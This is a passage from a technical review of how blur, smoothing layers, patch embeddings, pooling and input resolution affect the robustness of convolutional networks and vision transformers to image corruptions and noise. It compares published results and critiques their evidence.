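Comparing FLC Pooling with ASAP is safer, because Grabinski and colleagues trained both. Both layers prevent all aliasing, but ASAP leaves only about half as much of the energy of independent noise as FLC Pooling does. ASAP's average accuracy on ImageNet-C is 0.1 to 0.5 points higher in all five networks, so without aliasing, the stronger noise filter made very little difference to the average. The average may hide a larger effect, since noise makes up only a fifth of ImageNet-C. If all of the 0.25-point lead for ResNet-50 came from noise, the lead on the noise corruptions would be about 1.3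 points. ASAP also reduces the ripples that FLC Pooling leaves next to edges, so even this small lead may have another cause.

### Adaptive blur

Two later designs replace the fixed blur with a learned one. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) has the network predict separate blur weights for each position and group of channels. This makes the layer somewhat similar to attention, whose weights also depend on the image. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (Hossain, Teng and colleagues, 2021) has the network learn the strength of each blur but forces the blur to grow stronger with depth. If blur protects by removing noise, it should be strongest in the early layers. The paper also replaces the ReLU with a function that levels off for large values.

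Hossain and colleagues compared these designs in a ResNet-101. They calculate "mCE" as the average error over 17 corruptions without dividing by AlexNet's error, so their values are not comparable to the mCE values above.

| ResNet-101 | Clean error (%) | Error on 17 corruptions (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.6 | 61.1 | 38.5 |
| BlurPool | 22.6 | 58.5 | 35.9 |
| Blur weights predicted from the image | 20.7 | 58.0 | 37.4 |
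| Depth-adaptive blur and new activation | 18.6 | 56.4 | 37.8 |

The depth-adaptive network makes the fewest errors on corrupted images, but nearly all of its gain also appears on clean ones. BlurPool, which uses a fixed blur, loses the least accuracy when images are corrupted, so a blur that depends on the image has no clear advantage in robustness.

Depth-adaptive blur has its largest gains on noise, where the average error falls by 7.8 points, compared with 4.6 for BlurPool. Part of this gain may come from the new activation, because it limits the extreme values that noise produces. Hossain and colleagues tested the blur and the activation separately only for clean accuracy and stability under shifts, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the robustness gain.

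### More recent work

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the BlurPool test on ImageNet-C with a modern convolutional network. The chest X-ray paper uses BlurPool and ASAP, but does not test robustness to corruption. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) comes closest. It studies which design choices make vision models robust to Gaussian noise, and derives a rule that anti-aliased downsampling reduces noise energy by the square of the downsampling factor. Averaging 2 by 2 blocks of values leaves a quarter of the energy of independent noise, and averaging 4 by 4 blocks leaves a sixteenth. The rule does not predict how many images the network will classify correctly. In Zhang's results, the kernel that lets through the least noise did not have the lowest error on noisy images.

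An mCE near 70 was already far from the best that a convolutional network could do in 2020. *Compounding the Performance Improvements* combined anti-aliasing with several other changes to ResNet-50 and much stronger regularisation, and reached an mCE of 48.9 with 82.8% clean accuracy. In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, RandAugment alone lowered mCE by nearly 4 points, more than BlurPool did. A new test would have to start from a network trained with a modern recipe, and blur may improve such a network less.

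## Corruption robustness with smoothing layers

Smoothing layers make a small convolutional network more robust to corruption, but the evidence comes from CIFAR-100-C, not ImageNet-C. The evidence also doesn't show that low-pass filtering causes the gain. A smoothing layer removes high frequencies, averages neighbouring activations and makes the network easier to train, and any of these effects could explain the gain.

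### Results on small images and on ImageNet

Park and Kim trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without smoothing layers and tested it on CIFAR-100-C, which has 15 corruptions at five severities. They also trained both versions with Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 30% and averaged up to 50 predictions for each image. They augmented the training data only with random crops and flips, so any robustness to noise did not come from strong augmentation.

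Their main measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). If a network gives the correct label a probability of $p$, its NLL is $-\log p$, which is 0.69 when $p$ is 50% and 4.6 when $p$ is 1%. The corruption NLL, calculated for each corruption, uses the same formula as corruption error, with NLL in place of the error rate.

Smoothing layers lowered the mean of this score over the 15 corruptions, regardless of how many dropout predictions the network averaged. They also lowered the mean corruption error.

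The fall in error matters more for the low-pass explanation, because NLL depends on confidence as well as accuracy. On clean CIFAR-100 images, dropout cut the NLL of a VGG-16 from 2.05 to 1.13 even though accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.8%. A network can therefore improve its corruption NLL just by being less confident when it is wrong.

Neither score subtracts performance on clean images, and smoothing improved that as well.

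| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy without smoothing (%) | With smoothing (%) | NLL without | NLL with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.9 | 78.9 | 0.886 | 0.863 |
| ResNet-18 with dropout, CIFAR-100 | 77.3 | 78.9 | 0.848 | 0.801 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 67.6 | 71.7 | 2.016 | 1.851 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70.3 | 70.6 | 1.210 | 1.183 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.0 | 76.9 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
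| ResNeXt-50, ImageNet | 77.7 | 78.0 | 0.919 | 0.907 |

Some of the gain on CIFAR-100-C may therefore come from higher general accuracy. The published plots also pool all the corruptions, so they can't show whether smoothing helps more against noise than against fog, as it should if the low-pass account is right.

Smoothing layers raise ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet by 0.9 points, as much as BlurPool's longest kernel does. BlurPool also lowers mCE by about 3 points. Smoothing layers might do the same, but Park and Kim give no ImageNet-C score for any network, so it is unknown how much of the gap to a transformer smoothing closes. Their robustness tests on ImageNet cover only adversarial attacks and random noise in narrow frequency bands.

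### A weak point at 0.3π

In the noise test, Park and Kim added noise from one 0.1π-wide frequency band at a time. Smoothing layers made a ResNet-50 more accurate under high-frequency noise, as a low-pass filter should. The plain ResNet-50 was least robust to noise near 0.3π, where a wave repeats about every 7 pixels. It withstood noise between 0.6π and 0.8π, where waves repeat every 2.5 to 3.3 pixels, so its robustness did not simply decline as the noise got finer. If each band was a ring in the two-dimensional spectrum, the one at 0.7π also held more than twice as much noise energy as the one at 0.3π.

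This complicates the common statement that convolutional networks are vulnerable to high-frequency noise. The statement holds if "high" means everything from 0.3π upwards, as Park and Kim define it, and it agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that an ordinarily trained network is sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. But it does not mean that finer noise does more harm. A filter that removed only frequencies between 0.6π and 0.8π would remove noise that the network already tolerates.

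Park and Kim explain the pattern by the size of the convolutions. A 3×3 filter, they argue, averages out any wave that repeats within its width. The arithmetic looks promising at first. The average of three neighbouring values multiplies a wave of frequency ω by

$$\tfrac13(1+2\cos\omega),$$

which has a size of 0.73 at 0.3π, at most 0.21 between 0.6π and 0.8π, and 0.33 at π.

However, the first convolution of a standard ResNet-50 is 7×7. The 3×3 convolutions come later, when neighbouring positions are already four pixels apart, so three positions span far more than three pixels. If the 7×7 filters simply averaged their window, they would pass only about 5% of the amplitude of a wave at 0.3π, and the network should be robust to noise at that frequency, but it is weak there. It seems more likely that training has tuned the early filters to edges and textures of roughly this size, so noise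 of the same size disturbs them most. That would fit the other evidence that networks are most vulnerable at the frequencies they use.

The explanation also treats convolutions as low-pass filters, whereas Park and Kim call them high-pass filters in their later paper on transformers. A convolution can learn either behaviour, so each description can be true of some layers, but neither can safely be generalized to all convolutional networks.

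The protection from smoothing layers need not follow pixel frequency either. The first smoothing layer comes at the end of the first stage, where the grid is four times coarser than the image. If the earlier layers were linear, a wave at 0.3π in the image would reach this layer at 1.2π, which is indistinguishable from 0.8π on that grid, and the 2 by 2 blur would pass 31% of its amplitude along each axis. A wave at 0.5π would arrive at frequency 0 and pass in full. Max pooling and the ReLU make the actual effect more complicated, but blurring at this depth clearly differs from blurring the image.

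### Three effects of one layer

Park and Kim treat filtering as only part of the explanation. In their voting explanation, neighbouring activations are predictions about nearly the same thing, so averaging them works like an ensemble of networks. They find that smoothing layers share three properties with ensembles: lower variance in the feature maps, weaker high frequencies and a flatter loss surface.

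The first two are the same property under different names. For a blur with weights $h_m$ and frequency response $H(\omega)$, Parseval's theorem gives

$$\sum_m h_m^2=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}|H(\omega)|^2\,d\omega .$$

The left side is the share of independent noise variance that remains after averaging, and the right side is the share of noise energy that remains after filtering. Voting among neighbours and low-pass filtering are the same calculation, so no measurement on the layer's output could distinguish them.

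The theory of voting also requires neighbouring outputs to have similar image signal but uncorrelated noise. Park and Kim show that a convolution makes neighbouring outputs similar even when its input is pure noise. With three equal weights, for example, the noise in two adjacent outputs has a correlation of 2/3, so averaging them leaves 83% of the noise variance, compared with 50% if the noise were uncorrelated.

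The third property concerns training. Near a sharp minimum of the loss, a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. Park and Kim derive an approximate rule for networks with random predictions, such as those with dropout:

$$\text{sharpness}^2\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2}{\mu^2\,|\mathcal D|}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions averaged, $\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2$ is the variance of a single prediction's confidence, $\mu$ is the mean confidence and $|\mathcal D|$ is the number of training images. Averaging four independent predictions would halve the sharpness. The rule applies to complete predictions, so extending it to four neighbouring activations is an analogy.

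To check the idea, they measured the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, in a ResNet-18 with dropout. Smoothing layers reduced these eigenvalues, which give the curvature in the steepest directions. The NLL on the training images also fell from 0.0220 to 0.0194, so smoothing helped the network fit its training data, whereas a regulariser would usually make the fit worse.

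A single blur layer filters and averages feature maps and makes training easier, so a network trained and tested with one gets all three benefits at once. Park and Kim's presentation slides connect these effects, describing randomness in the feature maps as high-frequency noise that hinders training and that smoothing removes. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) instead credits BlurPool with low-pass filtering, and smoothing layers with stable features and a smoother loss, although both designs rely on a blur.

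Some results favour averaging or training over filtering. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet under two adversarial attacks: FGSM, which changes the image in one step, and PGD, which uses several.

| ResNet-50 | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.3 | 7.5 |
| Smoothing layers | 30.3 | 9.0 |
| Dropout, averaged predictions | 30.3 | 12.2 |
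| Both | 32.6 | 13.7 |

Dropout averages over random versions of the network and has no spatial filter, yet it helps as much as smoothing against FGSM and more against PGD. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because random predictions can also make it harder for the attacker to compute a good perturbation.

Park and Kim also averaged several dropout predictions at every training step, without any blur, and this lowered the NLL on test images. Smoothing still helps a dropout network on CIFAR-100-C that already averages 50 predictions. Averaging that many should already remove most of the randomness from dropout, so the remaining benefit probably comes from better training or from filtering the image itself.

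Their evidence from global average pooling is weaker. They treat this operation, which averages the whole final feature map before classification, as an extreme form of smoothing. They compared it with a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) classifier and concluded that averaging makes training easier. In ResNet-50, the averaging classifier does have the lower training NLL (0.0061 against 0.0071). But in ResNet-18, the network whose loss surface they plot, the MLP has the lower training NLL (0.0076 against 0.0124) and the higher test NLL (1.040 against 0.841). This looks like overfitting, which they say does not happen.

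On CIFAR-100-C, classifiers that take the maximum or median of the final feature map were about as accurate as the one that takes the average, although averaging gave better confidence estimates. Averaging at that point in the network therefore does not seem essential for accuracy on corrupted images.

The link from a flat loss to corruption robustness also needs its own evidence. Flatness describes small changes to the weights, while a corruption changes the image. In a fully connected first layer with weights $W$, a disturbance $\delta$ to the input $x$ has the same effect as a change in the weights:

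$$W(x+\delta)=\left(W+\frac{W\delta x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)x .$$

But this change to the weights differs from image to image, whereas flatness depends on how the loss responds to the same change for all images. In a convolutional layer, the altered weights would usually not form a convolution. A flatter loss may therefore come with better robustness without causing it.

### Blur in pre-activation networks

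The most direct challenge to a pure filtering explanation is that the effect of blur depends on what precedes it. A pre-activation network puts batch normalisation and the ReLU before each convolution instead of after it, so each stage ends with raw convolution outputs, which can be positive or negative. In a pre-activation VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, Park and Kim found that blur at the end of the stages raised the NLL, while the same blur after a bounded activation lowered it. They report the same pattern in VGG-19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and also with BlurPool.

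The blur has the same frequency response in both positions. If its benefit depended only on which frequencies it removes, putting an activation function before it should not change its effect from harmful to helpful. Park and Kim conclude that neighbouring activations can be combined like votes only after the network has turned them into something like probabilities.

A good defence of the low-pass account is that the blur may destroy useful signal when no activation comes before it. Suppose a filter that detects fine texture produces 4, −4, 4, −4. Averaging neighbours gives 0, 0, 0, which erases the texture. If a ReLU comes first, the row becomes 4, 0, 4, 0 and the averages are 2, 2, 2. The exact position of each stripe is lost, but the output still indicates that texture is present. The ReLU has moved information from a high frequency to frequency 0, where the blur can't remove it.

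The test images were also clean, so the blur had no added noise to remove and could only lose signal or change training. The experiment shows that blur can increase error on clean images, but not that it fails to remove noise. An earlier calculation suggests that blurring before the ReLU removes more noise than blurring after it, because the ReLU turns part of the noise into a constant offset that later blur cannot remove. Testing the same three networks (plain, blur alone, and blur after a bounded activation) on noisy images would show whether blur alone slows the loss of accuracy despite its higher error on clean images.

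Other results are also hard to reconcile with the rule that a bounded activation must come first. Swapping the order of a fixed blur and a convolution changes the output only near the borders. Blurring the last convolution's output in a pre-activation VGG-16 is therefore the same as blurring the ReLU output just before that convolution, provided no dropout layer lies between them. Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same order (ReLU, convolution, blur) for the strided convolutions in ResNet-50, which raises clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Max pooling follows the blur in VGG-16, which may explain some of the disagreement, but not why blurring harms pre-activation ResNets, where strided convolutions do most of the downsampling.

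The benefit of a bounded activation also does not always depend on blur. In an ordinary VGG-16 with dropout, dividing the activations by 5 at the end of each stage raised clean accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%, while blur alone raised it to 72.4%. Division by a constant treats every frequency alike, so much of blur's benefit in this network may come from making training easier. In ResNet-18, however, the division added 0.4 points and blur added 1.3.

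Attention does not follow the rule either, because no ReLU precedes the values it averages and they can be negative. Layer normalisation limits their size but not their sign. The residual connection may instead be what protects the signal in a transformer, since it carries an unsmoothed copy of every token past the attention layer. A blur layer could imitate this by averaging its input with the blurred version. Its response at π would then be one half instead of zero, and the texture in the example would survive at half strength.

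### Controls for the side effects of blur

Switching the blur on or off independently during training and testing can separate the effect of filtering from that of easier training. The table gives each explanation's predicted change in noise error relative to a plain network.

| Blur during training | Blur at test time | If filtering protects | If easier training protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Lower | No change |
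| Yes | No | No change | Lower |
| Yes | Yes | Lower | Lower |

The network with blur only at test time was trained without it, so its later layers have never received blurred features, and its batch normalisation layers expect the variance of unblurred ones. Before the test, one should recompute the batch normalisation statistics on clean training images with the blur in place. Even then, a failure to lower error would be weak evidence against filtering, since the mismatch could hide a real benefit. Hendrycks and Dietterich saw this risk in practice when denoising the input of a trained ResNet-50 raised its mCE. Lower error on noise would be strong evidence for filtering, because training is unchanged.

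A mild blur is the best place to start. Vasconcelos and colleagues trained networks on complete images, then removed one frequency band at a time from the test images. All the networks were more robust to losing high bands than low ones. The kernel should also be symmetric, such as [1, 2, 1]. A 2 by 2 average shifts the feature map by half a position, so switching it on or off would change the alignment as well as the frequencies.

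For blur only during training, removing the layer abruptly would cause the opposite mismatch. The blur can instead fade out over the last epochs. With $B$ for the blur and $z$ for the feature map, the layer outputs

$$(1-\alpha)z+\alpha Bz,$$

and α falls from 1 to 0. If the finished network is still more robust to noise, filtering at test time can't be the reason. A flatter loss would then be one possible cause, but the network might also have learned to rely on coarser features while the blur hid the fine ones. Measuring the Hessian eigenvalues alongside the noise error would help to tell these apart.

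*Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* is a partial precedent, though it modifies images instead of feature maps. It blurs and adds noise to training images while lowering the confidence of their labels, and reports better robustness on corrupted CIFAR, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. The method needs no extra filter at test time. However, blur and noise are also among the test corruptions, so training on similar corruptions may have helped.

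Comparing the fixed blur with a trainable kernel of the same size tests whether the low-pass shape matters. Each channel gets its own 3×3 kernel, which starts as the identity and can learn any weights, including negative ones. Adding these kernels after all four stages of a ResNet-50 adds about 35,000 weights to the network's roughly 25 million. After training, each kernel's frequency response shows whether it has become a blur. If the trainable version is as robust as the fixed one without being low-pass, an extra layer or more flexible training explains the robustness better than filtering does. If only the fixed blur protects against noise, the low-pass shape matters, although the benefit could still come from its effect on training.

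The adaptive filters of Zou and colleagues are similar to this control but can't replace it. In a ResNet-18 on small ImageNet images, accuracy was 66.5% without blur, 66.7% with a fixed Gaussian blur and 68.0% with kernels that the network predicted for each position and channel group. Extra capacity alone does not explain the gain, since widening the network added only 0.1 points for 0.7 million more parameters. But a softmax makes the predicted weights positive and sum to one, so these kernels can only average. In addition, the experiment measured clean accuracy and stability under shifts, not corruption error.

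Blur also widens the area of the image that each later filter draws on, and it blurs the gradients that flow back to earlier layers during training. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the first effect by moving the subsampling ahead of the convolution, so that the filter covers more of the image. With a three-value blur on the strided convolutions inside blocks, this gave 76.64% clean accuracy, compared with 76.88% for their usual design and 76.49% without blur. The benefit of blur therefore does not seem to come from the wider view. To test the second effect, one could train one network that blurs only the features and another that blurs only the gradients. Neither network would follow the true gradient of its loss, so training might become less stable.

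An experiment can separate the effects of averaging and spatial filtering only if it averages over something other than positions. *Learning Robust Kernel Ensembles with Kernel Average Pooling* (2022) proposes a layer that averages across channels, combining the outputs of different kernels. Averaging four channels with unrelated noise cuts the noise variance to a quarter, as a 2 by 2 blur does when the noise at each position is unrelated, but a wave that all four channels share passes at full strength, whatever its frequency. Channels computed from the same pixels share much of their noise, so the comparison has to match the two layers on the noise reduction measured in the trained networks, not on the number of values averaged. If channel averaging then protects against Gaussian, shot and impulse noise as well as blur does, the benefit does not depend on removing high spatial frequencies.

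## Noise filtering at the input: patches, stems, pooling and resolution

A vision transformer compresses each image patch into a token before the first attention layer. If this step removes much of the noise, low-pass filtering could explain the transformer's robustness even if its attention layers contribute little. Adding blur to the middle layers of a convolutional network would then imitate the wrong part of the transformer.

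### How much noise a patch embedding can remove

If one filter in the stem averages a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the variance of independent noise falls to 1/256. With a patch of 32 by 32 pixels it falls to 1/1,024. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, by Kim, Kawano and colleagues, extends this arithmetic to other kernels. For a stem kernel $K_k$ that is $k$ pixels wide, the noise gain $\gamma(k)$ is the share of independent noise energy that gets through, and

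$$\gamma(k)=\lVert K_k\rVert_F^2\le\frac{C}{k^2}.$$

The bound relies on an assumption about the kernel's frequency response:

$$|\widehat K_k(\omega)|\le(1+\beta k\lVert\omega\rVert)^{-1-\delta},\qquad \beta,\delta>0 .$$

As the kernel width k grows, the band of low frequencies it passes must shrink as 1/k in both directions, so the band's area and the noise energy shrink as 1/k². The same reasoning gives their rule for anti-aliased downsampling by a factor $s$. If the filter's width grows in proportion to $s$, the noise energy per output pixel is at most $C'/s^2$.

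Kim and colleagues call the assumption mild, but they checked it only on box and Gaussian kernels, which are low-pass by design. Taken literally, it excludes even a plain average, because near frequency 0 the bound falls linearly while the average's response is still flat. This matters little, since a plain average still obeys the 1/k² rule. More seriously, training can produce edge detectors and colour filters that violate the assumption. A kernel that copies a single pixel has a noise gain of 1 at any size, including 16 by 16.

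A transformer's stem does not have to remove any information. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 numbers, and a token in ViT-B, the medium-sized standard transformer, also holds 768. The embedding can therefore be a rotation that preserves the whole patch, including its noise. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so its embedding has to discard at least three quarters of the dimensions, but which ones it discards depends on training.

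The noise gain also ignores the picture itself. If a filter halves both the noise and the signal, nothing has improved. A more useful number for a trained embedding matrix $W$ compares the two:

$$R=\frac{\sigma^2\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{\mathbb E\lVert Wx\rVert^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the pixel noise and $x$ is a clean patch with the mean over the dataset subtracted. If $R$ is lower than the same ratio computed on the raw pixels, the stem has improved the balance between signal and noise.

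### Patch size in 1,174 pretrained models

Kim and colleagues tested the 1,174 pretrained models in timm, a public library of vision models, on ImageNet images with and without added Gaussian noise. The standard deviation of the noise was between 20% and 44% of the brightness range, roughly as strong as the two highest severities of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. They ranked the models by accuracy on each set of images and treated a higher rank on noisy images than on clean ones as a sign of robustness. Transformers with larger patches are more robust by this measure.

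Their own accuracy figures do not support this. ViT-B/16, with 16-pixel patches, fell from 79.15% to 62.21%, and ViT-B/32 fell from 74.90% to 58.44%. Both kept about 78% of their accuracy, yet ViT-B/16 climbed 375 places and ViT-B/32 climbed 506. The table shows all seven pairs in their main comparison that differ in patch size (16 or 32 pixels) but share the same model size, resolution and training recipe. The ImageNet-21k models were first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and SAM is an optimiser designed to find flat minima.

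| Model, training, resolution | Noisy accuracy, 16 / 32 (%) | Share of accuracy kept, 16 / 32 (%) | Places gained, 16 / 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet, 224 | 62.2 / 58.4 | 78.6 / 78.0 | 375 / 506 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet, 384 | 60.2 / 59.7 | 74.3 / 75.7 | 152 / 354 |
| ViT-S, ImageNet-21k, 224 | 62.4 / 57.1 | 76.7 / 75.2 | 165 / 443 |
| ViT-S, ImageNet-21k, 384 | 62.3 / 57.3 | 74.3 / 71.2 | −135 / 144 |
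| ViT-B, ImageNet-21k, 224 | 71.2 / 65.3 | 84.2 / 80.9 | 65 / 327 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21k, 384 | 70.9 / 63.7 | 82.4 / 76.4 | −79 / −25 |
| ViT-B, SAM, 224 | 57.1 / 51.3 | 71.2 / 69.7 | 169 / 353 |

The ranking places the larger patch ahead in all seven pairs, but the model with the larger patch keeps a greater share of its accuracy in only one. It loses fewer accuracy points in four pairs, by 0.1 to 1.8, and more in three, by 1.6 to 4.5. The model with the smaller patch is still more accurate on noisy images in every pair.

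The ranking misleads because the models start at different ranks on clean images. ViT-B/32 started 1,075th, so it had over a thousand models to overtake. Kim and colleagues justify the measure by assuming that accuracy falls roughly linearly as noise grows, so that a model overtakes others when its accuracy falls more slowly. But if two models lose accuracy at the same rate, the one that starts lower can still overtake more models. The number of points lost measures that rate without any ranking.

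According to the theorem, doubling the patch size should cut the noise energy to a quarter, which is like halving the noise's standard deviation. No effect in the table looks that large. One possible reason is that a larger patch only makes the averaging happen earlier. If later layers average four neighbouring 16-pixel tokens, the noise in the result is the same as in the mean of one 32-pixel patch. The larger patch also discards detail, which the network can't recover.

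Bhojanapalli and colleagues had already found that after pretraining on 300 million images, transformers with smaller patches were more accurate on ImageNet-C, though they note that smaller patches require more computation. When an attacker could shift an image by up to 16 pixels and rotate it by up to 30 degrees, transformers with 16-pixel patches were about as robust as comparable ResNets, while those with 32-pixel patches did much worse.

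### Resolution

The evidence on resolution is more consistent. ViT-S/16 lost 19.6 points of accuracy under noise with images 224 pixels wide and 24.5 points with images 384 wide. The main comparison by Kim and colleagues contains twelve such pairs, and the higher-resolution model lost more in all of them. In nine, it was also less accurate on the noisy images, despite being more accurate on clean ones. The size of the difference varied widely. ViT-Ti, the smallest model, lost 35 points at 224 pixels and 48 at 384, while a medium-sized model lost 11.4 at 256 and 11.6 at 384.

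The theorem on downsampling offers an explanation. Shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels (a factor of 1.71) leaves about 34% of the noise energy per pixel, but only if the noise is in the image before it shrinks. Noise added afterwards has the same strength per pixel at both resolutions, and the network can average over more pixels in the larger image. A test of resolution therefore has to fix whether noise is added before or after resizing.

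ImageNet-C supplies images already corrupted at 224 by 224 pixels, so a model built for 384 pixels has to enlarge the noise along with the image. Each of its 16-pixel patches then covers only about 9 by 9 pixels of the corrupted image and averages over about a third as many independent noise values as a 16-pixel patch would at 224. A transformer at 384 pixels and a convolutional network at 224 would therefore receive different amounts of noise per position even before their architectures had any effect.

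### Patch stems in convolutional networks

Putting a patch embedding into a convolutional network tests its effect more directly. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) did this in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* with four variants of ResNet, which all use depth-wise convolutions (these filter each channel separately) but arrange their blocks differently. They replaced the ordinary ResNet stem, a 7×7 convolution and max pooling, with a single linear layer over separate patches 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide, as in a transformer. They also tried a stem of four stacked 3×3 convolutions, each of which halves the resolution. They trained every network with the recipe of DeiT-S, a transformer with 16-pixel patches.

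The table gives the percentage error on ImageNet-C, apparently not divided by AlexNet's error. DeiT-S has an error of 42.8%.

| Network | Ordinary stem | 4-pixel patches | 8-pixel patches | 16-pixel patches | Stacked 3×3 convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-DW | 50.1 | 51.2 | 47.6 | 44.3 | 48.4 |
| ResNet-Inverted-DW | 47.7 | 48.8 | 45.4 | 42.5 | 46.2 |
| ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 47.9 | 48.9 | 46.3 | 43.9 | 48.4 |
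| ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | 49.0 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 49.0 |

Using 16-pixel patches in ResNet-DW closes 5.8 of the 7.3 points between its error on corrupted images and that of DeiT-S, although its clean error rises by 1.2 points. Relative to clean error, corruption adds 29.8 points of error to the ordinary ResNet-DW, 22.8 to the version with 16-pixel patches and 22.6 to DeiT-S. By this measure, changing the stem removes almost all of the difference between the convolutional network and the transformer, without any attention.

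The patch stem may lower the error more than the stacked stem because it is a single linear sum, while the stacked stem contains activation functions between its convolutions. A linear sum can average out noise before a ReLU turns part of it into a constant offset. Both stems remove max pooling and make the early blocks work on the same, much coarser grid, yet the stacked stem lowers the error by at most 1.7 points. The width of the window does not explain the difference either, because four stacked 3×3 convolutions with stride 2 draw on 31 pixels in each direction, almost twice the width of a patch. Wang, Bai and colleagues do not report errors for each corruption, so the advantage of the patch stem may not come from how it handles noise.

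Their other tests weaken one alternative explanation, that coarse early layers simply make a network rely less on texture. On Stylized-ImageNet, which gives photographs the texture of paintings, ResNet-DW's accuracy rose from 10.6% to 17.0% with 16-pixel patches and to 16.2% with the stacked stem. Both stems therefore reduced reliance on texture by about the same amount, but only the patch stem greatly improved performance on ImageNet-C.

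The stems rank differently under adversarial attacks. *Robust Principles* (2023) compared a stem of 4-pixel patches with a convolutional stem that delays part of the downsampling. Both withstood attacks better than an ordinary ResNet-50, but the convolutional stem was clearly better, which the paper attributes to its smaller stride and overlapping filters. On ImageNet-C, 4-pixel patches made three of the four networks in the table slightly worse. Results on attacks are therefore a poor predictor of which stem will help with ordinary corruptions.

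### Average and max pooling in the stem

The standard ResNet stem ends with max pooling over windows of 3 by 3 values. If the nine clean values are equal and the noise on them is independent with variance σ², the maximum exceeds the clean value by 1.49σ on average, and its mean squared error is 2.56σ². Keeping one of the nine values gives an error of σ², and averaging them gives σ²/9. These figures, from the analysis by Kim and colleagues, are for the extreme case. When one clean value is far larger than the others, max pooling returns that value with its noise, and the error is again σ².

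They also trained ResNet-50 from scratch with each kind of pooling on five small datasets of 7,000 to 16,000 images. They added noise only in testing, at half the strength used in the ImageNet experiment. The table gives accuracy on the noisy test images, averaged over five training runs.

| Dataset | Max pooling (%) | Plain subsampling (%) | Average pooling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
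| Caltech-101 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
| Aircraft | 27.3 | 24.7 | 43.1 |
| Birds | 26.1 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| Cars | 42.2 | 46.9 | 51.2 |

Average pooling ranks first on every dataset, but its lead over max pooling ranges from 15.8 points on Aircraft to 0.7 on Birds, and the lead on Birds is smaller than the spread between training runs. The gain on Birds also varies with the architecture. In ResNet-50-D, which has a different stem and different downsampling layers, average pooling gained 5.1 points on Birds and only 0.5 on Cars.

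This is some of the best evidence that an early low-pass filter protects against noise. In ResNet-50-D, average pooling changed clean accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.1 points, so a general improvement in accuracy can't explain the 13-point gain on noisy Aircraft images. Plain subsampling avoids the upward bias of max pooling but does no better across the five datasets (39.2% against 38.9% on average), so the benefit seems to come from averaging and not merely from removing the maximum.

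Further blur deeper in the network added little. Kim and colleagues tested ResNet-AA, which uses average pooling in the stem and in all later downsampling layers. Its accuracy under noise was within a point of that of a ResNet-50 with average pooling only in the stem on each dataset. In ResNet-50-D, the additional filters raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on Aircraft and Cars, but not on the other three datasets. This broadly matches the prediction that noise removal works best early in the network. It may also help explain why BlurPool has a modest effect on noise, since BlurPool takes the maximum before blurring.

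The width of the stem also matters. Kim and colleagues compared four published ResNet variants, two of which, ResNet-C and ResNet-S, lack average pooling in the downsampling layers and differ in stem width. The one with the wider stem was 8 to 21 points less accurate under noise. On four of the five datasets, this difference was larger than the one between ResNet-C and ResNet-D, which differ in the pooling, although Kim and colleagues concluded that pooling was the main difference between the four variants. The noise theorems do not predict an effect of stem width, so a blurred network and its baseline need the same number of channels in the stem.

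### Blurring the input and low-pass embeddings

Two papers from 2026 examine filtering at the input of existing transformers, but neither measures corruption error as ImageNet-C does. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked whether blur makes a model's behaviour more like people's. They blurred the test images for models trained on sharp ones, then compared the models' answers with those of people who had seen the unblurred images for a fifth of a second. The benchmark has 17 sets of altered images, including noisy photographs, sketches and silhouettes.

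For a large CLIP transformer with 14-pixel patches, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels raised shape bias from 0.60 to 0.96. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's outline when outline and texture conflict, counting only decisions that follow one or the other. Error consistency, which measures whether model and human fail on the same images, rose from 0.28 to 0.37. It is defined as

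$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two are both right or both wrong and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is how often this would happen by chance.

Accuracy on the altered images, however, fell from 78% to 72%, the same as the human average. Error consistency can therefore rise partly because the model makes more mistakes, and Wolff and colleagues argue that a model may have to lose some accuracy to agree more closely with people. The blur leaves only about 1.3% of the energy of independent pixel noise, so removing noise at the input is not enough to make this transformer more accurate overall. The average doesn't show what happened on noisy images alone, and a model trained on sharp images may also perform poorly on blurred ones.

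Blur changed agreement with people more in models with 14-pixel patches than in those with 32-pixel patches. Wolff and colleagues suggest that small patches bias a model towards fine texture, which blur removes. This would fit a stem that discards more detail as patches grow, but the result concerns the kind of mistakes a model makes, not how many it makes under noise.

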